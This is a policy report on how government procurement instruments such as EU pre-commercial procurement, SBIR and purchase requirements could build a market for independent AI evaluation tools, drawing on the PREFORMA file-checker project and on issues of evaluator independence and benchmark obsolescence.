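# Government procurement as a way to build a market for AI evaluation tools

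## AI evaluation and how public buying can create a market

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model or system can do, how reliably it does it, and what harm it could cause. Governments can use these tests when they buy AI systems for their own offices, hospitals and armed forces, and when they write rules for the companies that build those systems. Those companies hold much of the expertise and data that testing requires, so governments have few independent testers to turn to. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the non-profits and government institutes that specialise in testing the most capable models employ only a few hundred people full-time.

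Government procurement is one way to increase the number of firms that supply AI tests. A government can pay a firm to develop a test, order finished tests, or refuse to buy any AI system that has not passed one. Each gives firms a reason to enter a business they would otherwise avoid. Whether these firms can later survive without government support, and whether they stay independent of the companies they test, depends on who pays, who chooses the tester and how quickly the tests go out of date.

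### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has four parts: a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them, a rule for scoring the answers, and a judgement about what the score means. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, offers free software called Inspect for building evaluations, and its *Tutorial* includes a small test of cybersecurity advice. One task asks how to store passwords securely for a login database. The target answer is to use strong hashing algorithms with salt, which scramble each password irreversibly after mixing in random data. Inspect sends the model the question with an instruction to reply briefly, as a security expert would. An AI model then compares the reply with the target and marks it right or wrong. By default, this grader is the model being tested, but the user can choose another. People then have to judge whether a score,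 such as 85 right answers in a hundred, is good enough for a particular use, such as a help desk or a hospital.

A firm can package the first three parts as an evaluation tool and sell it many times. Carrying out the tests is an evaluation service.

Small changes to any part of an evaluation can greatly change the result. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar interactive environments. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reported that score for a run with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that feeds tasks to a model and collects its answers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%. OpenAI used its own harness, which changes two settings, and says the changes bring the test closer to real use and do not target ARC-AGI-3 in particular. That may well be right,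 but a buyer who sees only one score learns little without knowing who ran the test and how.

An evaluation's result also depends heavily on its scoring rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps) that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. The agent scores about 42% if it must succeed in all three attempts at a task, but 98% if one success in three is enough.

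### Who pays for evaluations, and what independence means

AI developers test their own models, and some also pay outside assessors or give them free use of a model. Philanthropy and AI companies both fund these assessors, according to Brundage and colleagues. Epoch AI, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, relies mainly on donors, including the philanthropic grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which gave it a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 (Epoch AI, *Funders*). METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models, also relies on donations, and AI companies give it model access and computing credit. Governments mostly fund their own institutes. The British institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, a centre within the standards agency NIST that was then called CAISI, had far less. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments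 of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) called philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a system that has to grow.

An evaluator is independent if the tested company does not own it, choose it or provide most of its funding. Ownership matters because an evaluator with a stake in the company loses money when the findings are bad. This problem arises in practice because many of the people who know most about advanced models hold shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require other team members to disclose theirs.

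A company that picks its own tester can pick a lenient one. *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, reports that respondents to its consultation feared auditors would be captured by those who hire them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said AI providers may hesitate to hire a rigorous auditor when others offer "more superficial exercises". Even without bribery, strict auditors could lose clients to lenient ones until, after some years, lenient firms dominate the industry. NTIA responded by favouring more federal support for independent auditing, through research money, prizes, datasets, computing power and help with access to AI systems. It also wanted government to build its own capacity to evaluate AI, as a backstop.

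Payment from the company being evaluated can corrupt an evaluator even if the company did not choose it, because an evaluator that depends on one client's fees cannot risk losing that client. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, ignored signs of fraud. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that those limits could work for AI evaluation because so few companies build the most advanced models.

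The three conditions can hold separately. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, paid Epoch AI to run Grok 4 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over publication, and that Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest part. OpenAI's position is more awkward because it paid for FrontierMath and holds 28 of the 48 problems used to score that part, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the problems OpenAI holds and 55% of the 20 that Epoch keeps to itself. If OpenAI had tuned the model to the problems it holds, the model should have done better on those. But the comparison covers few problems, and an arrangement that needs this kind of check after every release is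 still a poor one.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI developers pay for assessments without choosing the assessors. Each leading developer would put about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. This would remove the direct tie between a company and its tester, but an evaluator could satisfy all three conditions and still need the company's permission to see the next model before release. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes conceded that METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives", partly because it receives free access to models. METR now rules out gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its fundraising page, *METR*, but it still depends on those companies for access.

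### Who should develop the tests

Before a government can buy tests, it has to decide who should write them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes four arrangements. A public institute can do all the work itself, which protects classified information and keeps the work independent of AI companies, but is expensive and creates no outside suppliers. It can contract experts to work alongside its staff, which adds specialised knowledge without giving up oversight, but it has to coordinate the work with them. Grants to third parties, who develop tests on their own, do more to increase the supply of evaluators and allow more experimentation, but give the government less control over quality. Finally, AI companies can write the tests, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. They have the necessary expertise and access, but also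 an obvious interest in passing.

The right arrangement depends on the risk. Thurnherr and colleagues would have government itself test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, since that work may draw on classified material and needs deep access to the model. They would fund several outside groups to study whether a model helps people with unclassified steps towards such a weapon, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

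Thurnherr and colleagues' longer-term aim is a private market under public oversight. Public bodies would publish free tools such as Inspect and issue guidelines on which tests they want, and might give notice that those tests could become compulsory. They would also accredit evaluators and might temporarily take on some of their legal liability. Officials could negotiate access to models for evaluators, who would then rely less on contracts with the companies they test. They could also require AI companies to report on the tests they develop themselves. The researchers see direct support as useful for two to four years, and are less sure that it would be sustainable or desirable after that. These proposals are reasonable, but they leave open how much support a firm would need to enter the market.

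### When a firm will build a tool

Suppose that a firm builds an evaluation tool if

G + P + S ≥ F.

G is the margin the firm expects on government orders, after delivery costs and weighted by the probability of receiving those orders. P is the margin it expects on all other customers. S is the part of the development cost that the public pays, and F is the cost of building and updating the tool.

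In this invented example, a firm looking three years ahead is considering building a test for AI systems that draft decisions on welfare claims. Building the test costs $3 million and updating it costs $1 million a year, so F is 6. The firm sees a 50% chance of government orders with a margin of $2 million, so G is 1. It expects ten private customers at $150,000 each, so P is 1.5. Without public support, the left side is 2.5, so the firm stays out.

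An agency now offers a research contract that covers the whole cost of building. This raises S to 3 and the left side to 5.5, which is still less than 6. The firm may still take the contract, since it loses nothing by doing so. The contract produces a working prototype but doesn't create a market, because the firm stops once it has delivered the prototype. Three years of updates would cost 3, and sales would bring in only 2.5.

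Suppose instead that the government adopts a purchase requirement, buying welfare software only if it has passed a test of this kind. Every vendor that wants to sell to the government then needs a test, so the firm's private customers rise from 10 to 35. P is now 5.25 and the left side is 6.25, so the firm enters without a subsidy. But if a second firm builds a rival tool and the two split the business evenly, each has about 3.1 to cover a cost of 6. A government that wants competing testers therefore has to create enough demand to cover F several times over.

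Other instruments raise G. A framework agreement, such as the blanket purchase agreement used in the United States, approves suppliers and terms in advance but does not commit the government to spend anything until it places an order. If the agreement raises the chance of orders from 50% to 75%, G goes from 1 to 1.5, which changes little. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, on stated terms, if it meets a given specification. The British government has made one for AI hardware. If the promise carries a margin of $6 million and the firm puts its chance of meeting the specification at 80%, G becomes 4.8 and the left side becomes 6.3.

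| Instrument | Term it changes | Left side in the example (F = 6) | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | S | 5.5 | Who buys the finished tool |
| Pre-commercial procurement, the EU method of paying several competing firms for development in phases | S, for several firms at once | 5.5 for a firm that gets its full building cost | Any later purchase, which is a separate decision |
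| Framework agreement | G, through the chance of orders | 3.0 | Whether orders come |
| Purchase requirement | P | 6.25 | Who chooses and pays the tester |
| Advance market commitment | G, through a conditional promise | 6.3 | Whether the specification still makes sense on delivery |

Only the last two instruments lead the firm to enter the market, and neither guarantees a viable market, where suppliers cover their costs without depending on a single customer or continued subsidy. Under the advance commitment, one buyer provides about three-quarters of the firm's margin. The purchase requirement spreads the margin over many customers, but those customers are the companies whose products the firm tests. In the simplest version, they also choose the tester, as cloud companies do under FedRAMP, the US approval scheme for cloud services. So although the purchase requirement does the most for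 P, it can violate two of the three conditions of independence unless someone else assigns the testers or handles the money.

Brundage and colleagues recommend purchase requirements, with the strictest ones for health and defence, as a middle course between a mandate for the whole industry and doing nothing. Under their proposal, the government would specify which accreditations auditors must hold. They concede that some developers of advanced AI do not sell to governments, and a purchase requirement gives them no reason to buy a test.

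### Why the cost of AI tests is high

Tests of what the best models can do need more than the modest updating assumed for F in the example. The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025, the month it launched, the best model solved 6.3% of them and most leading models solved none, as Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems then used for scoring. Tier 4 had become nearly useless for ranking the best models within fourteen months, which is less time than many public procurements take.

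The first and last scores come from slightly different sets of problems because Epoch AI released a revised version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all its problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of these problems, so the cost of evaluation includes correcting errors that expert review misses.

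Replacing a worn-out benchmark can mean using a test that is expensive to run. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked AI systems to prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Nobody can leak the answers to open problems, so the test avoids one of the ways that benchmarks become unreliable. But at the budget of $300 per problem, one pass through the set can cost $20,400 for each model.

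Models have improved quickly at software tasks as well as mathematics. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 40% to more than 80% in a year. Tests also become less reliable when their contents become known. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included some of those flaws, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months, and the model scored 39%. A supplier of such tests needs new material several times a year.

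In the example, if the welfare test lasts one year and each replacement costs as much as the original, F over three years is 9, and no instrument in the table comes close to that. Slow purchasing adds to the problem, because an agency that writes its specification at the start of a long purchase may receive a test that every current model passes. For tests that go out of date this quickly, a contract for regular replacement is worth more to the buyer than a finished set of questions.

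Some tests last much longer. Anthropic distinguishes tests of new capabilities from regression tests, which check that a system still does what it did before. A system that works properly should pass regression tests nearly every time, so they remain useful even when scores are high. A check that welfare software applies the rules correctly stays useful until the rules change, and much of what governments buy needs checks like this. Harness software such as Inspect can also last longer than any particular set of questions. Because Inspect is free, it lowers F for every firm that writes tests to run on it, but it also lowers P for any firm that hoped to sell its own harness.

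## EU pre-commercial procurement and the file checkers it paid for

In pre-commercial procurement (PCP), European public buyers pay several competing firms to develop products in phases. Any later purchase is a separate decision, so the results depend heavily on whether the buyers make one. The American counterpart, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), also funds research in phases, but only at small firms.

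EU programmes have co-financed PCPs since 2009, on subjects from intensive care to supercomputing. One of them, PREFORMA, ran from 2014 to 2017 and paid for software that checks whether digital files conform to a standard. It is the closest precedent for buying AI evaluation tools through PCP, because the buyers wanted tools to test the output of other companies' software.

### How the procedure works

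A PCP starts with a market consultation, in which the buyers describe their problem and ask companies what they could offer. Between 70 and 300 companies and researchers usually take part, according to a presentation by Bos, a European Commission official (*Update on results from completed and ongoing FP7 and Horizon 2020 funded...*). The consultation is an early defence against lock-in, where a buyer depends on one supplier because switching would cost too much. A buyer who has heard from many firms is less likely to write a specification that only one can meet.

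The buyers then hold a tender and sign contracts with several bidders. In the design phase, each firm designs a solution and earns between €15,000 and €180,000. The firms with the best designs build prototypes, for €20,000 to €900,000 each. Those with the best prototypes develop and test a small number of first products, for €65,000 to €2.7 million. If one firm fails or raises its price, the buyers still have another that understands the problem. They can also compare working products before they commit to one, whereas in an ordinary tender they mostly compare what bidders promise. Small early contracts make it easier for small firms to bid. Small and medium-sized firms received 61.5% of the contract money, according to Bos, against an average of 29% in European public procurement.

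Suppliers own the intellectual property they create, and buyers keep some rights to use and license it, according to the European Commission's *Pre-Commercial Procurement*. Ownership lets suppliers sell the product elsewhere, which helps keep them from being locked in to one buyer. The buyers' licensing rights may let them bring in another firm to continue the work, but that firm would still need the original developers' knowledge, which a licence doesn't transfer.

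If a government used PCP to buy AI tests, this split would let suppliers who own their test questions sell them to the companies whose models the government wants to test. OpenAI already holds more than half of the problems used to score the hardest part of FrontierMath. The government would therefore have to restrict what suppliers do with the questions, which would reduce the revenue they should get from owning them.

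The last feature is the separation of research from large-scale purchase. A PCP can include some first products if supplies make up less than half of the contract's value. Any larger purchase needs a new competition, so the firm that developed the product cannot count on the order. This protects buyers from having to buy whatever their research contractor has built. Companies that had taken part in PCPs also wanted to keep the two separate. They told the Commission that most of the innovative start-ups would not have won a contract that combined research with wide deployment.

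Because PCP falls outside the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, buyers can also require firms to do most of the work in the EU or in countries associated with its research programmes. In AI evaluation, this condition could exclude American non-profits such as METR unless they moved much of their work to Europe.

### What happened to the firms

In April and May 2019, the Commission surveyed the participants in all 11 completed PCPs from its seventh research programme, which had funded projects from 2007 to 2013. Replies came from 94% of the 66 contractors and 98% of the 46 buyers. Bos reports that 86% of the contractors in the final phase had commercialised at least part of their solution. The figure was 75% for phase 2 contractors and 30% for those that left after phase 1. About half of all contractors said the solution had already increased their revenue.

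The gap between 86% and 30% is weaker evidence for PCP than it looks, because the buyers chose which firms would continue. They presumably kept the firms with the best products and the most capable staff, which would have had better prospects anyway. The survey had no control group of similar firms without a contract, so it can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the selection.

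In two of the projects, some firms brought products to market after the buyers had dropped them. SILVER, which paid for robots to help elderly people live at home, began with seven suppliers and kept three after the design phase. Five of the seven later sold their products. IMAILE, a project on personalised teaching software, went from seven suppliers to two, yet four brought a product to market. At least two firms in each project therefore reached the market without the final contract. The design contract may have been enough to help them, or they may not have needed help.

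The word "commercialised" also covers more than sales. Bos defines it as having a product on the market, and describes PREFORMA's file checkers as successfully marketed although anyone can download them for free. Sales could be modest when suppliers did charge. By 2019, SILVER's suppliers had sold about 350 eating aids, 245 powered gloves and 32 walking robots. Part of the difficulty was that, among SILVER's buyers, only the Swedish and Danish cities were responsible for buying equipment for elderly care. In the Netherlands, Finland and the United Kingdom, wide use depended on health reimbursement schemes that the cities did not control.

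What the buyers did next matters most to a firm deciding whether to build a product. Buyers in six of the 11 projects had deployed a solution. In three of those six, they had bought it within the PCP itself, and in PREFORMA the software was free, so they had nothing to buy. Only SILVER and the Human Brain Project, which needed supercomputers for brain simulation, had led to a purchase after the research ended. Buyers in three projects were preparing larger purchases with other public bodies.

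In the other five projects, or 45%, the buyers had not yet bought anything. Some were waiting for technical standards, certification or clinical trials, and others had to finish a different system first. The survey took place only one to two and a half years after the projects ended, so some of these buyers may have made purchases since. But a small firm may not be able to wait that long for its first large order.

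The Commission also reports that €37.4 million of investment in the 11 projects led to €171.5 million in additional venture capital and grants, or about €4.60 for every euro. Investors may well have taken a public contract as a sign of quality. But venture capitalists invest in the hope of future customers, and grants are more public money, so neither kind of funding proves that a firm can support itself. Some of the firms might also have raised the money without a PCP. One of SILVER's suppliers held investment rounds in 2013 and 2014, before it had finished the work.

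The high response rate makes it unlikely that the Commission heard only from satisfied participants. But the Commission sponsored the programme and ran the survey, and the firms, whose recorded advice included "More PCPs, please!", had reason to please a possible future funder.

The European Commission's earlier study, *Quantifying the impact of PCP in Europe* (2014), also known as SMART2014-0009, compared PCP with traditional procurement in information technology, which the survey did not do. It ran from April 2014 to September 2015, before any of the 11 projects in the survey had finished, so it could not measure whether their suppliers found customers. It also combined European and American experience, so it cannot settle how European buyers behave after a PCP ends.

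### Why European buyers seldom use it

Research and development makes up 0.6% of public procurement in the EU, compared with 3.5% in the United States and 5% in South Korea, according to the European Commission's *European Innovation Act* (2026), a proposed regulation. *Overcoming Legal Barriers for the Uptake of Innovation Procurement in the EU* (2025), by the EC Expert Group on innovation procurement, puts innovation procurement as a whole at 10% of public procurement in the EU, against 20% or more in other leading economies. The group wants the EU to reach 20%, with 17% for innovative solutions and 3% for research and development.

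The expert group blames cautious buyers for much of the shortfall. The EU added special procedures for innovative purchases in 1993, 2004 and 2014, but these buyers kept using the ordinary ones. The group concludes that every procurement procedure should be open to innovative offers. Yet it also recommends a new fast-track procedure for PCP, which cautious buyers could ignore as easily as the earlier ones.

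The Commission's explanation is different and makes the fast track more sensible. EU procurement directives cover research services only if the buyer pays the whole cost and receives all the benefits. Suppliers in a PCP keep the intellectual property, so most PCPs fall outside the directives, and national practice varies. A hospital or archive that wants to run a PCP with partners abroad has to work out which rules apply. A clear common procedure would help buyers who are willing but unsure of the rules, though it would do little for those who don't want the risk.

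The Commission proposed such a procedure on 9 September 2026 as part of the Innovation Act. It hopes to raise spending on research procurement from €17.3 billion a year to €86.4 billion, or 3% of all public procurement. On the same day it proposed a Public Procurement Act that would exclude research and development. Neither proposal has become law, and if the EU passed only the second, PCP would have even less legal basis than it has now. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv notes in *Finally, a proposal on IP in public procurement* that both proposals also contain rules on intellectual property.

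PCP does not include large-scale deployment, and the 2019 survey found few purchases afterwards. Open Future's *Public Procurement as a Strategic Lever for Digital Sovereignty* (2026) nevertheless recommends it as a way to link early funding directly to the deployment of new technology. To make that link, public bodies would have to plan and budget for the later purchase while the research was still under way. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, did not use PCP when it tendered for AI evaluations.

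### PREFORMA's competition for file checkers

Archives have to preserve files made with software they do not control. A document that opens today may depend on a linked image that will be gone in thirty years. PDF/A, a version of the PDF format for long-term storage, therefore forbids or restricts features such as external links and executable scripts. But software meant to produce PDF/A does not always follow the standard, and the programs for checking compliance were unreliable. CIDOC's *Preservation taken seriously* (2018), a presentation for museum documentation specialists, reports that one checker would accept a file that others rejected.

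Nine public bodies in eight countries, among them the Swedish National Archives and the city of Girona, joined to buy better file checkers. Interreg Europe's *Preservation formats for culture information/e-archives (PREFORMA)* puts their procurement budget at €2.8 million and describes how hard it was to reconcile the buyers' different expectations. They wanted one checker for PDF/A documents, one for TIFF images, and one for audio and video files. Each had to test a file against the published standard and the archive's own policy, report any faults, and repair simple errors in the file's metadata.

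The paper *veraPDF*, by McGuinness, Wilson and colleagues, describes the competition from the winning PDF team's side. The buyers chose six suppliers, two for each file type, and gave them four months to produce designs. They then picked one supplier per type. A consortium led by the Open Preservation Foundation, a membership body for archives and libraries, and the PDF Association built veraPDF. The Spanish firm Easy Innova built DPF Manager for images, and the French firm MediaArea built MediaConch for audio and video. The three suppliers finished their prototypes in December 2016, after twenty months of work, and then entered a six-month test phase.

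PREFORMA went from six suppliers to three, but competition for each file type ended at the design stage. The archives never compared two working PDF checkers, and if the veraPDF team had failed, they would have had no second team to turn to. The budget probably could not have paid for six prototypes, but without competing prototypes PREFORMA lacked the main protection against lock-in that PCP offers.

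The archives relied on open-source licences instead. Every supplier had to publish new versions every month and release its code under two licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute it. The veraPDF team built its early prototypes on an existing free component whose licence did not meet these terms. The archives allowed this temporarily, and the team later wrote its own replacement. Any archive can now hire another firm to maintain veraPDF, so the original developers cannot force it to accept unreasonable terms.

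### Who decided what counted as a valid file

The veraPDF team went through the PDF/A standard clause by clause and turned each requirement into a rule a computer could apply. It then made more than 1,500 test files, some that should pass the rules and some that should fail. This work exposed places where the standard was ambiguous and existing checkers disagreed. The team took these cases to a PDF Association working group, which also reviewed and approved the final rules and test files.

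The PDF Association is the trade group for companies that make PDF software, so its members helped decide when files made with their own products would pass. This could lead to vendor capture, in which suppliers shape the tests meant to constrain them. McGuinness and colleagues saw the partnership as a strength, because archives cannot employ a specialist for every file format and the industry could take problems to the standard's committee. The committee had decided not to revise the existing versions of the standard, but several of the problems led to improvements in the next version.

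Both views are reasonable. The published standard limited how far the industry could bend the rules, and the open test files let outsiders challenge a lenient interpretation. AI evaluation has fewer such limits. No agreed clause-by-clause standard exists for whether a model gives dangerous help with a cyberattack, so the people who write the test also decide much of what counts as passing. An AI industry group with the same power of approval would have far more room to favour its members.

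### How the archives tested the checkers

A buyer of an evaluation tool has to find out whether the tool works. *Proposal for an Evaluation Framework for Compliance Checkers for Long-term Digital Preservation* (Ferro, 2016) sets out a plan for doing this. Archives would supply real files, and the testers would add artificial ones with known faults. Experts would label each file correctly, for example as "compliant" or with the name of a particular fault. Suppliers could develop their tools on one set of files, while the archives hid the labels for a separate test set so that nobody could tune a checker to them.

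Preparing the answers was difficult. Ferro ruled out cheap labelling by volunteers because only specialists could judge the files. Those specialists would probably use existing checkers to help them, which could carry the old checkers' mistakes into the answers. They might also disagree with one another. Ferro noted that assessors agree on only 30% to 50% of cases in tests of search engines.

Accepting a bad file is also worse than rejecting a good one. A wrongly rejected file causes some unnecessary work, but a wrongly accepted file goes into the archive, which may not discover the problem until decades later. A plain accuracy score counts both errors equally, and it can be misleading when faults are rare. If 10 files in 1,000 contain a forbidden attachment, a checker that never reports an attachment is right about the other 990, so its accuracy is 99% even though it has missed every fault.

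The testers therefore calculated a second score for each label:

½ × (faulty files flagged ÷ all faulty files + sound files cleared ÷ all sound files).

Here "faulty" and "sound" refer only to the fault under test. The useless checker in the example scores ½ × (0/10 + 990/990), or 0.5, which is no better than guessing. In *Evaluation of Conformance Checkers for Long-Term Preservation of Multimedia Documents*, Ferro, Silvello and colleagues (2018) call this score the area under the curve and report it next to each tool's accuracy, averaged over all labels.

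| Checker | Type of file | Labels tested | Accuracy | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| veraPDF | PDF/A documents | 78 | 0.981 | 0.850 |
| DPF Manager | TIFF images | 43 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MediaConch | Audio and video | 56 | 0.998 | 0.962 |

An archive that saw only veraPDF's 98% accuracy would think the tool better than it was. Its second score was 0.85, which means that, if it hardly ever raised a false alarm, it caught only about 70% of the true cases, averaged over the labels. The share of bad files that got through could differ from 30%, because the average gives a rare fault as much weight as a common one, and a file with one missed fault may fail for another.

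DPF Manager's perfect score also calls for some caution. Ferro and colleagues ran the tests several times, and the developers corrected their tools between rounds until the results were good. This is a sensible way to improve a checker, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the checker will fail on new files, because the developers have already learned from the test. The evaluation was not fully independent either, since one developer sat on each four-person panel that defined the faults, and the developers are among the paper's authors. A buyer who wanted an unbiased error rate would need new files and testers who had no part in the project.

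The archives also had 21 people try the tools in two sessions, in many cases on their own files. On average, they rated the tools' usability at 3.95 out of 5. A separate group of 22 people, mostly from small and medium-sized museums, had more trouble. They could run DPF Manager, but they were helpless when it produced technical reports in English, and they did not know what to do with a file that failed. An expert who reviewed MediaConch similarly complained that it reported errors without explaining how to interpret or correct them.

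The museum staff also found a use for DPF Manager beyond preservation. They could check the work of the outside companies that museums often pay to digitise their collections. Public bodies that buy AI systems are in a similar position, since they often lack the expertise to judge what a supplier has delivered. The museums' experience suggests that a score or an error message will help these buyers little unless somebody explains what to do about it.

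### Who uses the checkers and who pays for them

Within a year and a half of the project's end, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded the checkers. Bos lists about 32,000 downloads for veraPDF and DPF Manager and 15,000 for MediaConch. These are respectable numbers for specialist software, though they don't show how many people kept using it. MediaArea already had a far more popular free program, MediaInfo, which identifies the technical properties of media files. MediaArea's *The MediaConch Presentation at IASA* (2015) reports 4,000 MediaInfo downloads a day. At that rate, MediaInfo was downloaded about as many times in four days as MediaConch was in eighteen months.

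The licences that protected the archives from lock-in also let anyone copy the software, so suppliers couldn't earn much by selling it. Makers of existing commercial PDF/A checkers now had to compete with a free, publicly funded product. The Pentagon later made a similar choice when it released some of its AI testing tools as open source. A government may reasonably decide that a free tool is worth more to the public than an industry selling checkers, but it should not then expect sales to pay for the tool's upkeep.

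The veraPDF team knew this before the funding ended in 2017. It considered subscriptions, sponsorship, grants and paid consultancy. The Open Preservation Foundation took over the software, and Dual Lab, a member of the original consortium, has continued to fix errors and help users. The PDF Association's working group still settles disputes about the standard. The foundation repeatedly pointed out, in announcements collected on the same page as its *veraPDF 1.24 released*, that only its members were paying for the software, through membership fees, and asked other users to join or donate.

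The arrangement has lasted. Invest in Open Infrastructure's *veraPDF*, a directory entry updated in July 2025, lists the project as having one to five full-time staff and contributions as its main source of money. The team has released a new version at least once a year and added checks for accessible documents. It described itself as "fairly self sufficient" but said it would need more money for dedicated developers, and that its current developers work on the project as time allows. Adobe and other software makers use veraPDF's test files to check their own products, which the licence lets them do for free.

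The other two checkers are harder to trace. MediaArea still develops MediaConch, and Debian's *Package*, an entry in the operating system's software catalogue, lists version 25.04, which suggests a 2025 release. It is unclear who pays for this work, although a company with an established product can spread its costs more easily than a new company can. DPF Manager passed to the Open Preservation Foundation under a licence for further development and commercialisation. New versions appeared in 2018 and 2019, but it is also unclear who maintains it today.

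PREFORMA produced at least two tools that outlived their public funding, which is more than many research projects achieve, but it did not produce a viable market. Public money paid to build veraPDF, and a small group of members has since paid to maintain a tool that everyone can use. The group can afford this partly because the standards change slowly. The committee left the existing versions of PDF/A unchanged, so a test file from 2016 is still correct, and the team mainly has to fix errors and add support for new versions.

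The same funding would not keep a test of advanced AI up to date. PREFORMA took three and a half years from its call for tenders to its end, far longer than the hardest part of FrontierMath stayed useful. Even THALEA, a PCP for monitoring intensive-care patients that Bos presents as fast, took a year and a half. PCP is therefore better suited to harnesses and regression tests than to questions that stop being useful within months. Buyers who wanted such questions would need to set money aside for replacements before the PCP began.

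## The US small business research programme (SBIR)

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme in 1982, and European buyers later adopted its staged competitions for pre-commercial procurement (PCP), as Rigby (2013) notes in *Review of Pre-commercial Procurement Approaches and Effects on Innovation*. Federal agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

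The evidence on SBIR is better than the European Commission's survey of PCP contractors, which had no control group. The Energy Department and the Air Force score or rank their applicants, and economists have used those scores and rankings to compare firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one.

### Three phases, two of them with money

Any federal agency that spends at least $100 million a year on research outside its own laboratories must reserve 3.2% of that money for SBIR. Eleven agencies do so. They publish topics, and small firms compete for awards under each one. Phase 1 usually pays about $150,000 for nine months of work to test whether an idea is feasible. Firms that succeed can apply for phase 2, which pays about $1 million over two years for a prototype. Phase 3 is the sale of the finished product, to the government or anyone else.

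Phase 3 has no dedicated money. The 3.2% comes out of research budgets, so an agency that wants to use the product normally has to pay for it from other funds, often through officials who had no part in the research. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019), an evaluation written for the Energy Department, reports that such purchases are common at the Defense Department but do not happen at the Energy Department. A firm with an Energy Department award therefore has to find customers outside the department.

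An agency can give a phase 3 contract to the firm that did the research without a new competition, which PCP does not allow for large purchases. This gives the firm more reason to expect an order, but it also exposes the agency to lock-in, because only one firm may have a suitable prototype by then. In the Navy's contests, about 40% of phase 1 firms go on to phase 2, and at most one firm per contest receives a phase 3 contract, according to a research summary in Microeconomic Insights.

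For the hypothetical firm deciding whether to build a welfare test, one award from each phase would add $1.15 million to S, the public share of its costs. The left side would rise from $2.5 million to $3.65 million, still far below the required $6 million. SBIR would bring this firm into the market only if the awards also made government orders much more likely.

SBIR is open only to for-profit American firms with fewer than 500 employees and at least 51% American ownership, which rules out non-profit AI evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI. The terms are otherwise generous, since firms keep their intellectual property, contribute no money of their own and give the government no shares. But an application can occupy one or two employees full-time for two months, which is a serious burden for a firm of five.

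SBIR is also slow. Rigby cites targets for cutting the wait before phase 1 from 6.5 months to 4, and the wait before phase 2 from 11.5 months to 6. Even if an agency met both targets, a firm would need 43 months to go from proposal to finished prototype. By then, a test of the most advanced models would probably be out of date.

### What an early award does for a firm

Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, compared early SBIR winners with similar firms over a decade. The winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital, but only in regions with plenty of it. Winning several awards helped a firm no more than winning one. Comparing winners with similar firms can't fully rule out the possibility that officials picked firms that would have grown anyway.

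Wallsten (2000) was more pessimistic. He studied 367 winners and 90 rejected applicants from the early 1990s, as Howell recounts in slides published by the US National Academies. He found that the awards had no measurable effect on employment and displaced research that the firms would otherwise have paid for themselves.

In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell dealt with the selection problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above the cut-off for an award with those just below it. Because these firms are otherwise very similar, a jump in later results at the cut-off is probably an effect of the award.

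The Energy Department's competitions suit this method well. On average, 11 firms compete for fewer than two awards. Officials rank the applicants, and a separate office then decides how many will win. Because the officials don't know where the cut-off will fall, they can't adjust the ranking to place a favoured firm just above it.

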